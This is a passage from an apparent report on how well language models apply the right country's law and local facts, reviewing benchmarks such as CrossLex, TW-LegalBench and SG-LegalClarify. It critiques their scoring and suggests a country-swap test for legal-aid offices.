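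These percentages don't show how often real users are given the wrong country's law, because the prompts are bare noun phrases and people seldom write to a chatbot that way. Someone with a problem often mentions a council, a currency or a city that indicates the country, and can answer a follow-up question. Wang and Suresh didn't study users, so nobody knows how many would have noticed a foreign rule or acted on it.

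One annotator labelled the full set. A second person relabelled 150 replies and agreed on 125 of them, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level and 1 is perfect agreement. Labelling errors at that rate could shift the figures by several percentage points, but they are very unlikely to explain the gap between 74.5% and 2.4%.

The Chinese prompts are also less neutral than the English ones. They use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. Some of the wording is also mainland usage, such as the Chinese term for "administrative reconsideration", which names a mainland procedure that Taiwan calls something else. So part of the default to Chinese law may be a reasonable response to these clues. A ministry in Taipei would learn more by running the prompts in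 traditional characters with Taiwanese terms.

### Defaults in other languages

English and Chinese are each tied to one very large country, so they may not be typical of other languages. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 44 questions in 12 languages. The questions cover facts that vary by place, such as the legal drinking age, the emergency number or the date of the constitution, and annotators supplied the right answers for 49 countries and regions.

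In languages other than English, 50% of the replies contained the American answer. Some overlap is expected because some countries have the same rules as the United States. Indonesia's drinking age, for example, is also 21. Such coincidences would account for 26% of replies, leaving an excess of 24 percentage points.

This result isn't directly comparable with the 0.7% for American models writing in Chinese, because the two studies count different things. Wang and Suresh recorded the main country in a reply, while Mor-Lan and colleagues recorded any reply that included the American answer. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one, which is more unnecessary than wrong. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. For example, when asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date of the US Constitution. Another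 8.7% gave an answer that fits the United States and some speakers of the language but not others, such as answering "911" to a Spanish question about the emergency number, which is correct in Mexico but not in Spain.

Replies tended to favour the larger countries among those that share a language. Spanish replies favoured Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua, and English replies favoured the United States over Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. Population explained about 40% of the variation between places. An Austrian office should therefore check for German rules as well as American ones.

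Hidden instructions may also change which country's law a model applies by default. Some chat products pass the user's location to the model without showing it in the conversation. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) added location data to prompts that had nothing to do with place. Geographic references then appeared in 8.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies and in 31.7% of a small Llama model's, up from 0.04% for the Llama model without the data. Even the word "Unknown" in the location field raised the rate, by up to 72 times. The default measured through a developer API may therefore differ from the one people get in the app.

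Naming the country removes the ambiguity, but models still sometimes give another country's answer. When Mor-Lan and colleagues put a line such as "Locale: Mexico" before each question, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes were American answers. This suggests that American answers are harder to eliminate than other errors, though it doesn't mean that the more accurate models give them more often.

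### Matching three countries to their rules

In *CROSSLEX*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to find where models substitute one jurisdiction's law for another's. They chose 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law that arise in China, California and Germany alike. They wrote seven variations of each issue, producing 385 sets of facts that don't indicate a country, and turned these into 6,149 questions.

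In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract's validity may depend on whether the guardian ratifies it. German law may require the legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards. In California, the contract may be voidable by the minor. If the parents object but the teenager wants to keep the membership, the contract ends in China and Germany, apart from exceptions such as small everyday purchases. It stands in California, where the right to cancel belongs to the teenager.

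Three kinds of task use the same facts:

- **Single country:** the question names one country or state, and the model picks the right conclusion for it.
- **Combination:** each option lists a conclusion for all three places, and the model picks the option that has all three right.
- **Matching:** the model gets a pool of conclusions and assigns one to China, one to California and one to Germany.

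The model must also cite the law behind its answer. Yang and colleagues combine the two in a score called Grounded Joint:

GJ = (1/*N*) × Σ (1 if answer *n* is right, otherwise 0) × F1ₙ

*N* is the number of questions, and F1ₙ measures how well the model's citations for question *n* match the key. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the model's citations that are in the key and recall is the share of the key's citations that the model gave. Suppose the key for the German membership question has one provision, and a model answers correctly but cites both that provision and an irrelevant one. Precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so the question scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. A wrong answer would score 0 even if its citations matched the key.

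Here are the accuracy figures, without citations, for five of the 17 models.

| Model | Single country | Combination | Matching: all three right | China right | California right | Germany right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 91.8% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 47.6% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
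| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 45.3% | 42.4% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% | 42.4% | 77.8% | 66.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models know each country's law fairly well but often fail to match the right conclusion to the right country. This finding would matter to anyone who plans to use one model in several countries, but the figures support it less well than they seem to.

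### Why the CrossLex scores need care

The near-perfect scores on the single-country and combination tasks partly result from how the questions were selected. A language model wrote the candidate questions, and three others (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) answered them without seeing the answer key. A question was kept only if all three gave the same answer and their citations fitted the approved sources. Legal reviewers then checked the remaining questions. Requiring the models to agree removes unclear questions, but it also removes clear ones that leading models find hard. A score of 99% on this test therefore doesn't show that a model would score 99% on Chinese, Californian or German law in general.

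The same filter makes the matching scores puzzling. It kept only matching questions on which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed, yet their successors, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got well under half of those questions fully right. It seems unlikely that an update removed that much legal knowledge.

The per-country figures for GPT-5.6 are even stranger. If all four matching percentages refer to the same questions, the model got no country right on at least 42.5% of them. The three country scores add up to 47.6 + 46.6 + 50.7 = 144.9 correct matches per 100 questions. The fully correct questions account for 3 × 43.7 = 131.1 of these, leaving 13.8. Each partly right question has at least one of those remaining matches, so at most 13.8% of questions were partly right, and at least 100 − 43.7 − 13.8 = 42.5% had no country right. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives at least 48%.

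On nearly every question, GPT-5.6 seems to have got either all three places right or none. Confusion about the law rarely produces that pattern. A model that mixes up China and Germany still gets California right, and one that shuffled the three correct conclusions at random would get exactly one right half the time and none right a third of the time. Llama 3.3, a much older and weaker model, matched California correctly on 77.8% of questions, compared with 46.6% for GPT-5.6.

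Citation scores also fell by about half between the combination task and the matching task for GPT-5.6 (39.3% to 18.7%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (49.7% to 24.4%), but barely changed for Claude (52.1% to 51.5%) and Qwen. The scoring program may have been unable to read about half of the replies from GPT-5.6 and Gemini, perhaps because they were cut off or in an unexpected layout. That would lower answer and citation scores by roughly the same proportion. This is an inference, and reading the raw replies would settle it. It also assumes that the percentages share a denominator, but a caption in the paper mentions "multiple denominators".

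Claude and Qwen made more believable errors. On the questions they failed, they usually had two of the three countries right, again assuming the scores share a denominator. Some of those errors are probably real substitutions, but others may come from conclusions that hardly differ. In the membership example, China and Germany both make the contract depend on a parent's approval, so a model might have to tell their conclusions apart by whether the text uses "guardian" or "legal representative". A model that swapped the two would lose the point, but its answer would not mislead the family.

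The citation results are better evidence of a weakness. Almost all answers to single-country questions were right, but the best Grounded Joint score on those questions was 66.6%, from the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and Claude and GPT-5.6 both scored just under 60%. Nearly all of the loss comes from citations. Some citations marked wrong may be valid provisions that the answer key omits, but a lawyer would still have to check every one. A search tool that supplied legal texts in the right language improved the scores only slightly.

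CrossLex therefore doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 confuses the three legal systems. Its design is still good, because it keeps the facts identical, changes the country and checks the source separately.

### Wrong law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) kept the language fixed and changed only the place. They took 100 problems from an online legal-advice forum, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic, and rewrote them without local terms. They asked three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to solve each problem for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, cite a specific provision and summarize it. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries.

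| City named in the question | Any error in the law | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The study calls all of these errors hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Only 0.5% of the replies cited a statute that didn't exist. The other faulty replies cited a real statute but gave the wrong section or misdescribed its content, so a quick search for the statute's title would not reveal the error. For example, one Sydney reply said that a court may issue an arrest warrant when a defendant fails to appear, but the provision it cited lets an offender challenge the revocation of a parole order.

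With 300 replies per city, the gap between Los Angeles and each of the other two cities is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between London and Sydney is less certain, at least when all kinds of error are counted. The models are two years old, so the rates are weak evidence of how current chatbots perform.

Sydney's results also differ by level of government. Errors appeared in 39% of the replies that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies throughout Australia. All 32 replies that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales, were wrong. Curran and colleagues suggest that models are trained on less text about the laws of smaller places. This fits the pattern, but they could not check it because the developers don't publish their training data.

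How the law is organized may matter too. For the same problems, the models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London, because California gathers much of its law into a few large codes, which makes the right source easier to find. The forum's users are also mainly American, so the problems may be ones that are easy to answer under American law.

### Foreign rules and outdated ones

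Curran and colleagues recorded that a summary was wrong, but not whether it described another place's law. That is hard to establish for a paragraph of text but easier for a number. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked for the income limits of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The limits are percentages of the federal poverty level and vary by state. The 153 questions covered the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and each question named the state.

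Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered each question twice, with no search tool and little or no reasoning. For infants in New Mexico, GPT gave 405%, which is New York's limit. GPT gave the same wrong answer both times, matching another state's figure, on 47 questions, and Claude did so on 37.

Many of those matches were misleading. Claude gave 41% for parents in Oklahoma, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's in 2018, so the answer may be out of date. After Feng removed answers that matched the state's own earlier figures, or the same figure calculated under another convention, 25 substitutions remained for GPT and 10 for Claude. A stricter check left 15 and 8. Some of these could still be coincidences, because the 51 places share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit.

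If a model answers a question about Austrian law with a deadline that matches German law, it may have applied the German rule or an Austrian rule that has since been reformed. Giving the model the current Austrian statutes would correct either error, but only the first is a reason to doubt that the model distinguishes the two countries' laws.

Curran and colleagues asked every question ten times and found that the more often a model repeated a reply, the less likely that reply was to be wrong. Varying answers are a useful warning sign. But GPT gave the same wrong figure twice on 62 of Feng's 153 questions, so a consistent answer still needs checking.

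### Questions whose answer changes with the country

A test can also check whether naming the country changes a model's answer. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) introduces *LocalNewsQA*, a set of 18,700 multiple-choice questions in English about 17 countries. Of these, 17,000 name the country. The other 1,700 leave it out, and each comes with a second country where the correct answer is different.

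In one such question, a province expands full-day kindergarten for four- and five-year-olds, and the model must pick the pair of programme names likely to appear in the news coverage. The answer is "JK-SK" (junior and senior kindergarten) for Canada and "Pre-K-K" for the United States. A model that always picks "Pre-K-K" is right half the time, so its accuracy looks respectable even though the country doesn't affect its answer.

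Mukherjee and colleagues therefore score the two versions together. A model gets an exact pair if it answers correctly for both countries. A margin switch is easier to get, because the model only has to rate the Canadian answer above the American one when the prompt specifies Canada, and the American answer above the Canadian one when the prompt specifies the United States, however it rates the other options. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero on both measures.

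Accuracy for each country doesn't determine how often a model answers both questions in a pair correctly. A model that gets 80% of each country's questions right could get both right in anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs.

The team used the test to check whether labelling training text helps. They trained small models from scratch on news articles, some with each article's web address, country and continent at the top and some without. When the test prompt supplied the country, the labels raised the margin-switch rate from 6.0% to 7.8% in one-billion-parameter models and from 21.4% to 24.1% in three-billion-parameter models. Increasing the model size helped far more than adding labels. Even the best rate is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing at random on each half, which means these models usually preferred the same answer for both countries.

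Commercial models are far larger, so their rates could be much higher. The questions also come from news and cover schools, sport and public bodies, with little law. GPT-5.4 wrote the candidate questions, and automatic checks against web sources removed the weak ones. Three people then reviewed a sample of 100, and a majority accepted all 50 ordinary questions and 46 of the 50 paired ones. The most common fault was that the answer did not clearly differ between the two countries.

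### Asking with the country unnamed, named and swapped

These studies suggest a simple local test. A consumer-advice office in Berlin could ask a model, "My 16-year-old signed up for a paid membership without asking me. Can I get out of it?" It would ask once as written, once with "We live in Germany" added at the end, and once with "We live in California" added instead, keeping everything else the same. Comparing the answers would narrow down the problem.

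| No country named | Germany named | California named | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks where the family lives | German rule | Californian rule | No problem on this question |
| Californian rule | German rule | Californian rule | Wrong default: put the country in the prompt |
| Californian rule | Californian rule | Californian rule | Substitution: supply the German statute or try another model |
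| German rule | German rule | German rule | The model may be ignoring the country's name |

The last row shows why the swap is useful. Without it, the model would appear to make no mistakes in Berlin, even though it might be ignoring the words "We live in Germany". It could then give a wrong answer to a client who has just moved from California and asks about a contract made there.

One question isn't enough evidence, so the office needs a set of questions whose answers differ between the countries. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. When a question names no country, there is no single right answer, so the office should count how many replies assume each country, how many compare several and how many ask which one applies. For the two versions that name a country, it should report accuracy for each country and the share of pairs with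 both answers right.

The United States is an obvious choice for the swap, as is a larger country with the same language, such as Germany for an Austrian office. Before the test, a lawyer should write down each country's current rule and the home country's recent past rules, so that an outdated answer isn't mistaken for a foreign one. The lawyer should also check the cited provisions separately from the answers.

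The office should run the questions several times, in each language its clients use, and in the product they will see. If it later adds a system prompt that places all users in Germany, it has to repeat the swapped version in particular, because the prompt may correct the default but also lead the model to apply German law when a client names California.

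## Testing a model on one country's law

The Berlin office's hundred questions can show whether a model keeps German and Californian rules apart, but they cover very little German law. Measuring how well a model knows a country's law requires a broader test, and researchers have built four main kinds.

| Kind of test | What the model does | What a good score shows | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
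| Multiple-choice exam | Picks one of several answers | It recognizes the right rule among alternatives | Finding the rule unaided and explaining it |
| Essay with an official marking scheme | Writes an argued answer about invented facts | It spots the issues examiners look for | Messy or incomplete facts |
| Judgment prediction | Reads the facts of a real case and predicts the outcome | It can reproduce what courts decide | Whether it reasoned or remembered the case |
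| Client scenario with missing facts | Questions a simulated client, then advises | It knows which facts matter | The behaviour of real clients |

*TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on Taiwan's law, using the first three kinds of test. The models, language and legal system stay the same, so the results show how much scores depend on the kind of test. These are the scores of seven of the models.

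| Model | Multiple choice | Essay points fully correct | Prison term within 3 months | Statutes cited correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.0% | 28% | 50.3% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 76.7% | 29% | 40.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.9% | 28% | 39.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% | 20% | 21.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 9% | 16.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 60.5% | 4% | 18.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-Taiwan-8B | 44.9% | 1% | 56.8% | 9.9% |

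### Multiple-choice exams in Taiwan and Japan

Taiwan's Ministry of Examination publishes the questions and answers of its national exams. Chen and colleagues collected 16,493 legal questions from 2020 to 2024, which involve 781 Taiwanese laws and each have four options and one right answer. The questions come from the bar exam and from exams for civil servants, police officers and court staff, whereas most tests of models on one country's law use only the bar exam.

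The ministry doesn't publish separate pass marks for the legal questions, but its overall pass marks average roughly 70% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores above that range, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 score within it. The test has so many questions that the margin of error is under one point, so sampling chance can't explain the order of the top models.

Nearly all the models were weaker on administrative law, which consists of many obscure statutes that change often. Claude scored 78.1% on administrative law and 89.4% on constitutional law. All 13 models got the same 290 questions wrong. Those questions covered 149 statutes, including the act that set up the National Palace Museum.

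In one of those 290 questions, a widower gives his first son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and his second son NT$1.5 million to open a business. He dies leaving NT$3 million in cash. How much does the first son inherit? The arithmetic is easy for anyone who knows that Taiwan's Civil Code treats money for starting a business, but not money for study, as an advance on the inheritance. The estate therefore counts as NT$4.5 million, and the first son gets half, NT$2.25 million, entirely in cash. Eleven models answered NT$1.5 million, which results from either ignoring both gifts or counting both. The other two answered NT$0.75 million, as if only the money for study counted.

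Past exam questions circulate online, so a model may have seen them in training. Chen and colleagues looked for a drop in scores on the 2024 exams and found none. This is some evidence that prior exposure did not inflate the scores of models released in early 2024, before most of those exams took place. It is little evidence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5, which came out in the second half of 2025 and could have trained on all five years of exams.

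*JBE-QA* (Cao, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) splits the multiple-choice questions from Japan's bar exams of 2015 to 2024 into 3,464 statements for models to judge true or false. The statements cover the Constitution, the Civil Code and the Penal Code. Of the 26 models tested, proprietary ones with reasoning switched on did best, ahead of models specialized in Japanese. Constitutional questions were generally the easiest, as in Taiwan.

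Splitting exam questions into separate statements makes it hard to tell whether a model would pass the real exam. Suppose a question contains five statements and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Guessing also scores about 50% on the separate statements, since half are true. A score on JBE-QA therefore isn't comparable with a candidate's exam result, or with a score on Taiwan's four-option questions.

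### Essays and the bar exam

Future lawyers, judges and prosecutors in Taiwan also have to write essays. The ministry publishes marking schemes that list the points an answer should make. Chen and colleagues gave the models 117 essay questions and had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mark each listed point as correct, partly correct, wrong or missing.

Five models reached the pass mark of the lawyers' exam, which about 11% of human candidates pass. Three (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2) came close to the average score of admitted candidates. This is strong evidence that general-purpose models can learn the law of a fairly small jurisdiction. Qwen3-235B is openly available, so a ministry could run it on its own computers.

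No model passed the exam for judges and prosecutors, which uses the same questions with different weights and admits only 1% to 2% of candidates. The top 3% of examinees scored over 100 marks out of 800 more than Qwen3-235B, the best model. But the newest model in the study dates from December 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these results aren't evidence that current models would fail.

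A candidate needs about 350 of the 900 marks for the legal subjects, or 39%, to pass. That may be a sensible threshold for people starting a career, but it allows far more gaps than a legal-aid office could accept in advice that no lawyer checks. GPT-5 got 29% of the marking points fully right and left out 32% altogether.

Human examiners didn't mark the models' essays. Chen and colleagues cite research in which AI grades of legal essays correlated with experts' grades at 0.78 to 0.93. But a grader who gave every essay 50 marks too many could have the same correlation and would pass many more candidates.

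The order at the top is uncertain too, so these results don't give a buyer good reason to choose Qwen3-235B over GPT-5. Qwen3-235B has the highest total marks in both exams, but GPT-5 has more points fully correct (166 to 115 out of 580) and fewer wrong (42 to 88). The totals can favour a different model from the counts because a partly correct point earns 30% to 70% of its marks, a wrong one can earn up to 30%, and some points are worth more than others. The exam totals also leave out 2020.

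Switzerland has a larger set of essay questions. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,537 questions in English and German from 340 exams in 116 law-school courses. The open questions come with reference answers and guidance on the expected reasoning, such as which issues to spot and which rules to recall. Models struggled most with open questions that need several steps of reasoning. The exams come from many courses, so there is no single pass mark.

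### Predicting what a court decided

For the third kind of test, Chen and colleagues gave the models the facts of 535 Taiwanese criminal cases, five for each of 107 kinds of offence, and asked them to name the applicable provisions and state the sentence. Rare crimes count as much as common ones, so the scores don't show how well the models handle the typical case in a Taiwanese court.

Llama-Taiwan-8B, the smallest model in the table, was trained on Taiwanese text and did best at predicting prison terms. Its predictions were within three months of the actual term in 56.8% of cases, compared with 50.3% for Claude. It also cited statutes more accurately than any other model. But it came last on the essays, where it often repeated itself until the answer broke down. Chen and colleagues infer that it had memorized court judgments, which Taiwan publishes in bulk.

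The effect on the ranking is large. Multiple-choice scores and fully correct essay points put the 13 models in much the same order, with a Kendall correlation of 0.83. The correlation between multiple-choice scores and prison terms is only 0.36 for the 12 models with both results, but it rises to 0.82 without Llama-Taiwan-8B and Breeze-7B, another small model trained on Taiwanese text. A court administration that tested models only on published judgments could end up buying the one that had memorized the most old cases.

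A model can pass the bar exam and still get nine out of ten citations wrong. Every model did badly on citations, and even Llama-Taiwan-8B got only 9.9% right. For Claude, 24.1% of the citations were to provisions that don't exist and 70.2% were to real provisions that the court hadn't applied. The scoring program read citations down to the paragraph and subparagraph, so some of the wrong citations may be near misses. The models also worked from memory, without the statute book a judge would have.

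### Clients who leave out facts

Exam questions contain every fact needed to answer them, but people with legal problems rarely know which facts matter. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) object that research on legal benchmarks often assumes models can help people without a lawyer, although the benchmarks don't measure this.

The most detailed test so far covers Singapore's law. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) presents SG-LegalClarify, which the American data company Scale AI built with IMDA, a Singaporean government agency. Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions in ten areas of Singapore law. They deliberately omitted facts needed to answer 760 of these questions and paired each of the 760 with a complete version, for a total of 1,860 scenarios.

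In one example, a driver caught speeding on an expressway asks what the penalty will be. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and the driver's existing demerit points. A model can ask a simulated client for these facts before it answers. Three AI graders then check the reply against the experts' criteria, which total 12,546.

Without web search, the best of 19 models met 69.8% of the mandatory criteria, and the average was 53.8%. With search, the best reached 77.8% and the average was 63.0%. Models were still weak at recalling the right rule, meeting only 56.5% of the criteria for it even with search.

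Without search, models also failed to ask any clarifying question in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts, and they asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the complete scenarios. On average they asked about only 39% of the facts the experts considered relevant. Even when a model with web search asked about every missing fact, it reached the right conclusion only 55.6% of the time, the wrong one 32.1% of the time, and no conclusion in the remaining trials.

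Sehwag gives no scores for named models, so readers can't tell whether models rank differently in Singapore than on an English or American test. A developer's claim to have the best legal model remains unchecked for Singapore until somebody publishes the ranking.

### Same language, different law

Taiwan and Singapore are useful natural experiments because each has its own law but shares a language with a country whose law is heavily tested. If a model's skill came mainly from knowing the language, a model that scored well on mainland Chinese law should also score well on Taiwan's, and one that scored well on American law should also score well on Singapore's.

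The advantage Chinese models have on mainland law is hard to find on Taiwanese law. On *CLAW*, which tests recall of mainland statutes, the four Chinese models took the top four places and OpenAI's were far behind. On Taiwanese statutes, Qwen3-235B cited 2.4% correctly, about the same as GPT-5 (2.6%) and less than Claude (5.7%). It also came fourth on the multiple-choice questions, behind three American models. The two comparisons use different tasks and partly different models, and Qwen3 is several months older than the three models ahead of it. But the results are what one would expect if the Chinese models' advantage came from mainland legal texts rather than from fluency in Chinese.

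Only GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B appear both in this study and in the earlier table of New York and Chinese exams, so the rankings can be compared directly for only this pair. GPT-4o led by 9.6 points in New York and by 5.7 in Taiwan, while the two were level on the mainland exam. For this pair, the Taiwan result is closer to New York's than to the mainland's, even though Taiwan and the mainland share a language.

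Training on Taiwanese text helped. Llama-Taiwan-70B scored 63.4% on the multiple-choice questions, ahead of the general Llama-3.1-405B, which is almost six times its size. An older experiment by Shao, in *Semantic Specialization of Legal LLMs via Large-Scale Fine-Tuning on Jurisdictional MCQs*, shows that such training can also lower scores. After further training on 70,000 Taiwanese legal questions, Breeze-7B rose from 40.7% to 48.6% on one set of Taiwanese law questions. On 300 questions from the 2023 bar exam it gained less than three points, which could be chance, and on the English MMLU it fell from 56.0% to 51.5%. With only 5,000 training questions, it got slightly worse at Taiwanese law.

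For Singapore, only score levels can be compared, and that comparison is easy to get wrong. On the LegalBench tasks of Guha and colleagues, the top three models scored between 88.3% and 88.6% in October 2026. The best score on the Singapore test was 77.8%, with web search, so models appear to score at least ten points lower on Singaporean law than on American law.

But scores fall by as much within the United States. Experts wrote the 262 questions on American immigration law in Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) and set the marking criteria. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 75.4%, 13 points below its 88.5% on LegalBench, which also tests American law. Most of the apparent drop in Singapore may therefore come from the harder format, in which the model has to produce a full answer and graders check it against a list. To measure the effect of Singapore law itself, somebody would have to write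 matching scenarios for both countries and grade them the same way.

Scores in the seventies are also hard to judge without knowing what lawyers would get. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that AI products answered legal research questions more accurately than lawyers in a blind-graded comparison by Vals AI. The lawyers did better on complex questions involving several jurisdictions, where confusing the laws of different countries or states would do most harm.

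### Same law, different language

The reverse experiment keeps the law fixed and changes the language. Chen and colleagues translated Taiwan's 2024 multiple-choice questions into English and simplified Chinese and gave them to GPT-4o. Its overall score hardly changed, so its errors came mostly from the law rather than the language of the questions.

Results on some topics differed from the average. In English, GPT-4o did better on Taiwanese statutes based on American law, such as the act that makes public servants declare their property, probably because the terms match closely. It did worse where the answer depends on a specific Taiwanese figure, as in tax or labour disputes. English and Chinese also have more legal text than any other languages, so the result may not hold for Estonian or Swahili.

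*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* tests small models from 2024 and 2025 in more languages. Three of its five legal datasets consist of EU legislation and court judgments in official translation. These documents work well for comparing languages, because an EU regulation has the same legal effect in Greek as in French. For the same reason, they don't test national law, so a model could summarize the Greek text of a regulation perfectly without knowing anything about Greek tenancies.

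Scores were not always highest in English. When Gemini 1.5 Flash picked out the key phrases of EU court judgments, an AI grader gave it 3.79 out of 5 in Maltese, 3.77 in English, 3.50 in French and 3.32 in Greek. The gap between Maltese and English is too small to matter, but it is striking that the model did as well in a language with only about half a million speakers. When Gemini had to spot unfair clauses in online terms of service, it got about 52% right in Polish and between 43% and 45% in English, German and Italian.

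The researchers then changed the instructions, telling the model to judge only the legal effect of each clause and not to hesitate to give a strong verdict. Scores rose to 66% in English, 65% in Polish, 63% in German and 61% in Italian. The new wording added about 22 points in English, far more than the gap between any two languages. Comparisons between languages should therefore test several instructions in each, because the effect of a poor prompt may look like the model's weakness in that language.

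The study also found that a model's answers generally varied less in English when it repeated a task. The repeated runs didn't use legal questions. They used XNLI, a general test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A small Llama model also gave very consistent answers in Thai, but only because it chose the same label almost every time. Its accuracy was 34%, no better than guessing among the three possible labels.

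The Swiss exams in LEXam showed the widest gap between languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 74% of the four-option questions right in English and 51% in German. Its predecessor had scored 48% and 40%, so the gap grew from 8 points to 23 as the model improved. On the open questions, the gap shrank from 0.94 to 0.52 on a five-point scale.

The English and German questions may cover different subjects, so these figures may not be a serious warning for a German-speaking court. A Swiss course taught in English is more likely to be about international law or legal theory than about the details of Swiss debt enforcement, and a model would do better on those subjects in any language. Separating the effect of language from the effect of subject would require testing models on German questions and careful English translations of them, the approach used in Taiwan.

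### Explaining the law and finding local help

A tenant with an eviction notice needs to know the law, and may also need the name of an office that can take her case this week. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 AI systems on both tasks, using scenarios about the law of six American states. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reported that the systems met 78% to 87% of the experts' criteria when they explained legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% when they had to name a specific service, such as a local legal-aid group or a court's self-help centre.

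The systems could search the web and ask the simulated client questions, so they could have found the information. But for 21 of the 23 systems, at least 70% of the final replies referred the client to a national legal directory, which left her to work out which of the listed programmes served her area.

Qwen 3.8 Max, a Chinese model, came first on a test of American state law and services with 76.37%, according to its Vals AI page, *Qwen 3.8 Max*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was close behind at 74.94%, and Vals AI regards the gaps among the top three as within the margin of error. No model reached the 80% that Vals AI had set as the threshold for a dependable first contact. On LegalBench, the leaders were two Claude models and a Gemini model, though the two tests covered different sets of models.

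All of this happened in the United States, whose law and institutions probably make up more of the training text than any other country's. Nobody has run the same test in Kenya or Austria, but there is little reason to expect better referrals there.

Choosing the right service from a list is a much easier task. *That's So FETCH* (2025) tested a system that combined several language models to sort 419 real requests to a lawyer referral service into legal categories. The right category was among the system's first two guesses 97.4% of the time. The system was given the list of categories and didn't have to supply the names of offices. A legal-aid organization could likewise give the model a current list of local offices, with the areas and kinds of case each one accepts. The organization's test should then use real addresses near the boundaries of those areas and include an office that has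 recently closed.

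## Testing local history, geography and everyday facts

A model can be fluent in English and understand tenancy law without knowing the address of a legal-aid office. It can learn Czech grammar from a modest amount of text because every page uses it, but only a few of those pages may name the town where Tatra lorries are made. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) links a model's recall of facts to its size and to how often the topic comes up. Facts about small places come up rarely, so a model can write a country's language well and know little about the country. In the Basque quiz, models scored 10 to 30 points lower on questions about the Basque Country than on questions about the wider world, though both sets were in the same language.

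### Kinds of local mistakes

A wrong answer about a place can come from several kinds of confusion. The table pairs real test questions with the wrong answer each kind would produce. The question about a drink comes from *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of regional Chinese. The others come from *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025), a quiz about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine.

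| Kind of mistake | Question | Right answer | Mistaken answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous namesake | Which street in Kharkiv is the House with Chimeras on? | Chernyshevska Street | Bankova Street, where the better-known house of that name stands in Kyiv |
| Wrong place | What is the highest peak of the Belianske Tatras? | Havran | Gerlach, the highest peak of the Tatras as a whole |
| Wrong date | When was the Battle of White Mountain? | 1620 | 1618, when the Bohemian revolt began |
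| Another region's meaning | A Malaysian or Singaporean recalls drinking "踢球" (literally "kick ball") in coffee shops. What does it mean? | Milo, a chocolate malt drink | Playing football |
| Invented fact | Who founded the peace marathon in Košice? | Vojtech Bukovský | A plausible Slovak name with no link to the race |

The football reading is one of the wrong options in RegioZH. The other mistaken answers are illustrations, but researchers have recorded similar errors. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) found models citing the World Bank as the source of false statistics. Libovický and colleagues also cite a study of dishes from the former Soviet states, in which models often confused the countries.

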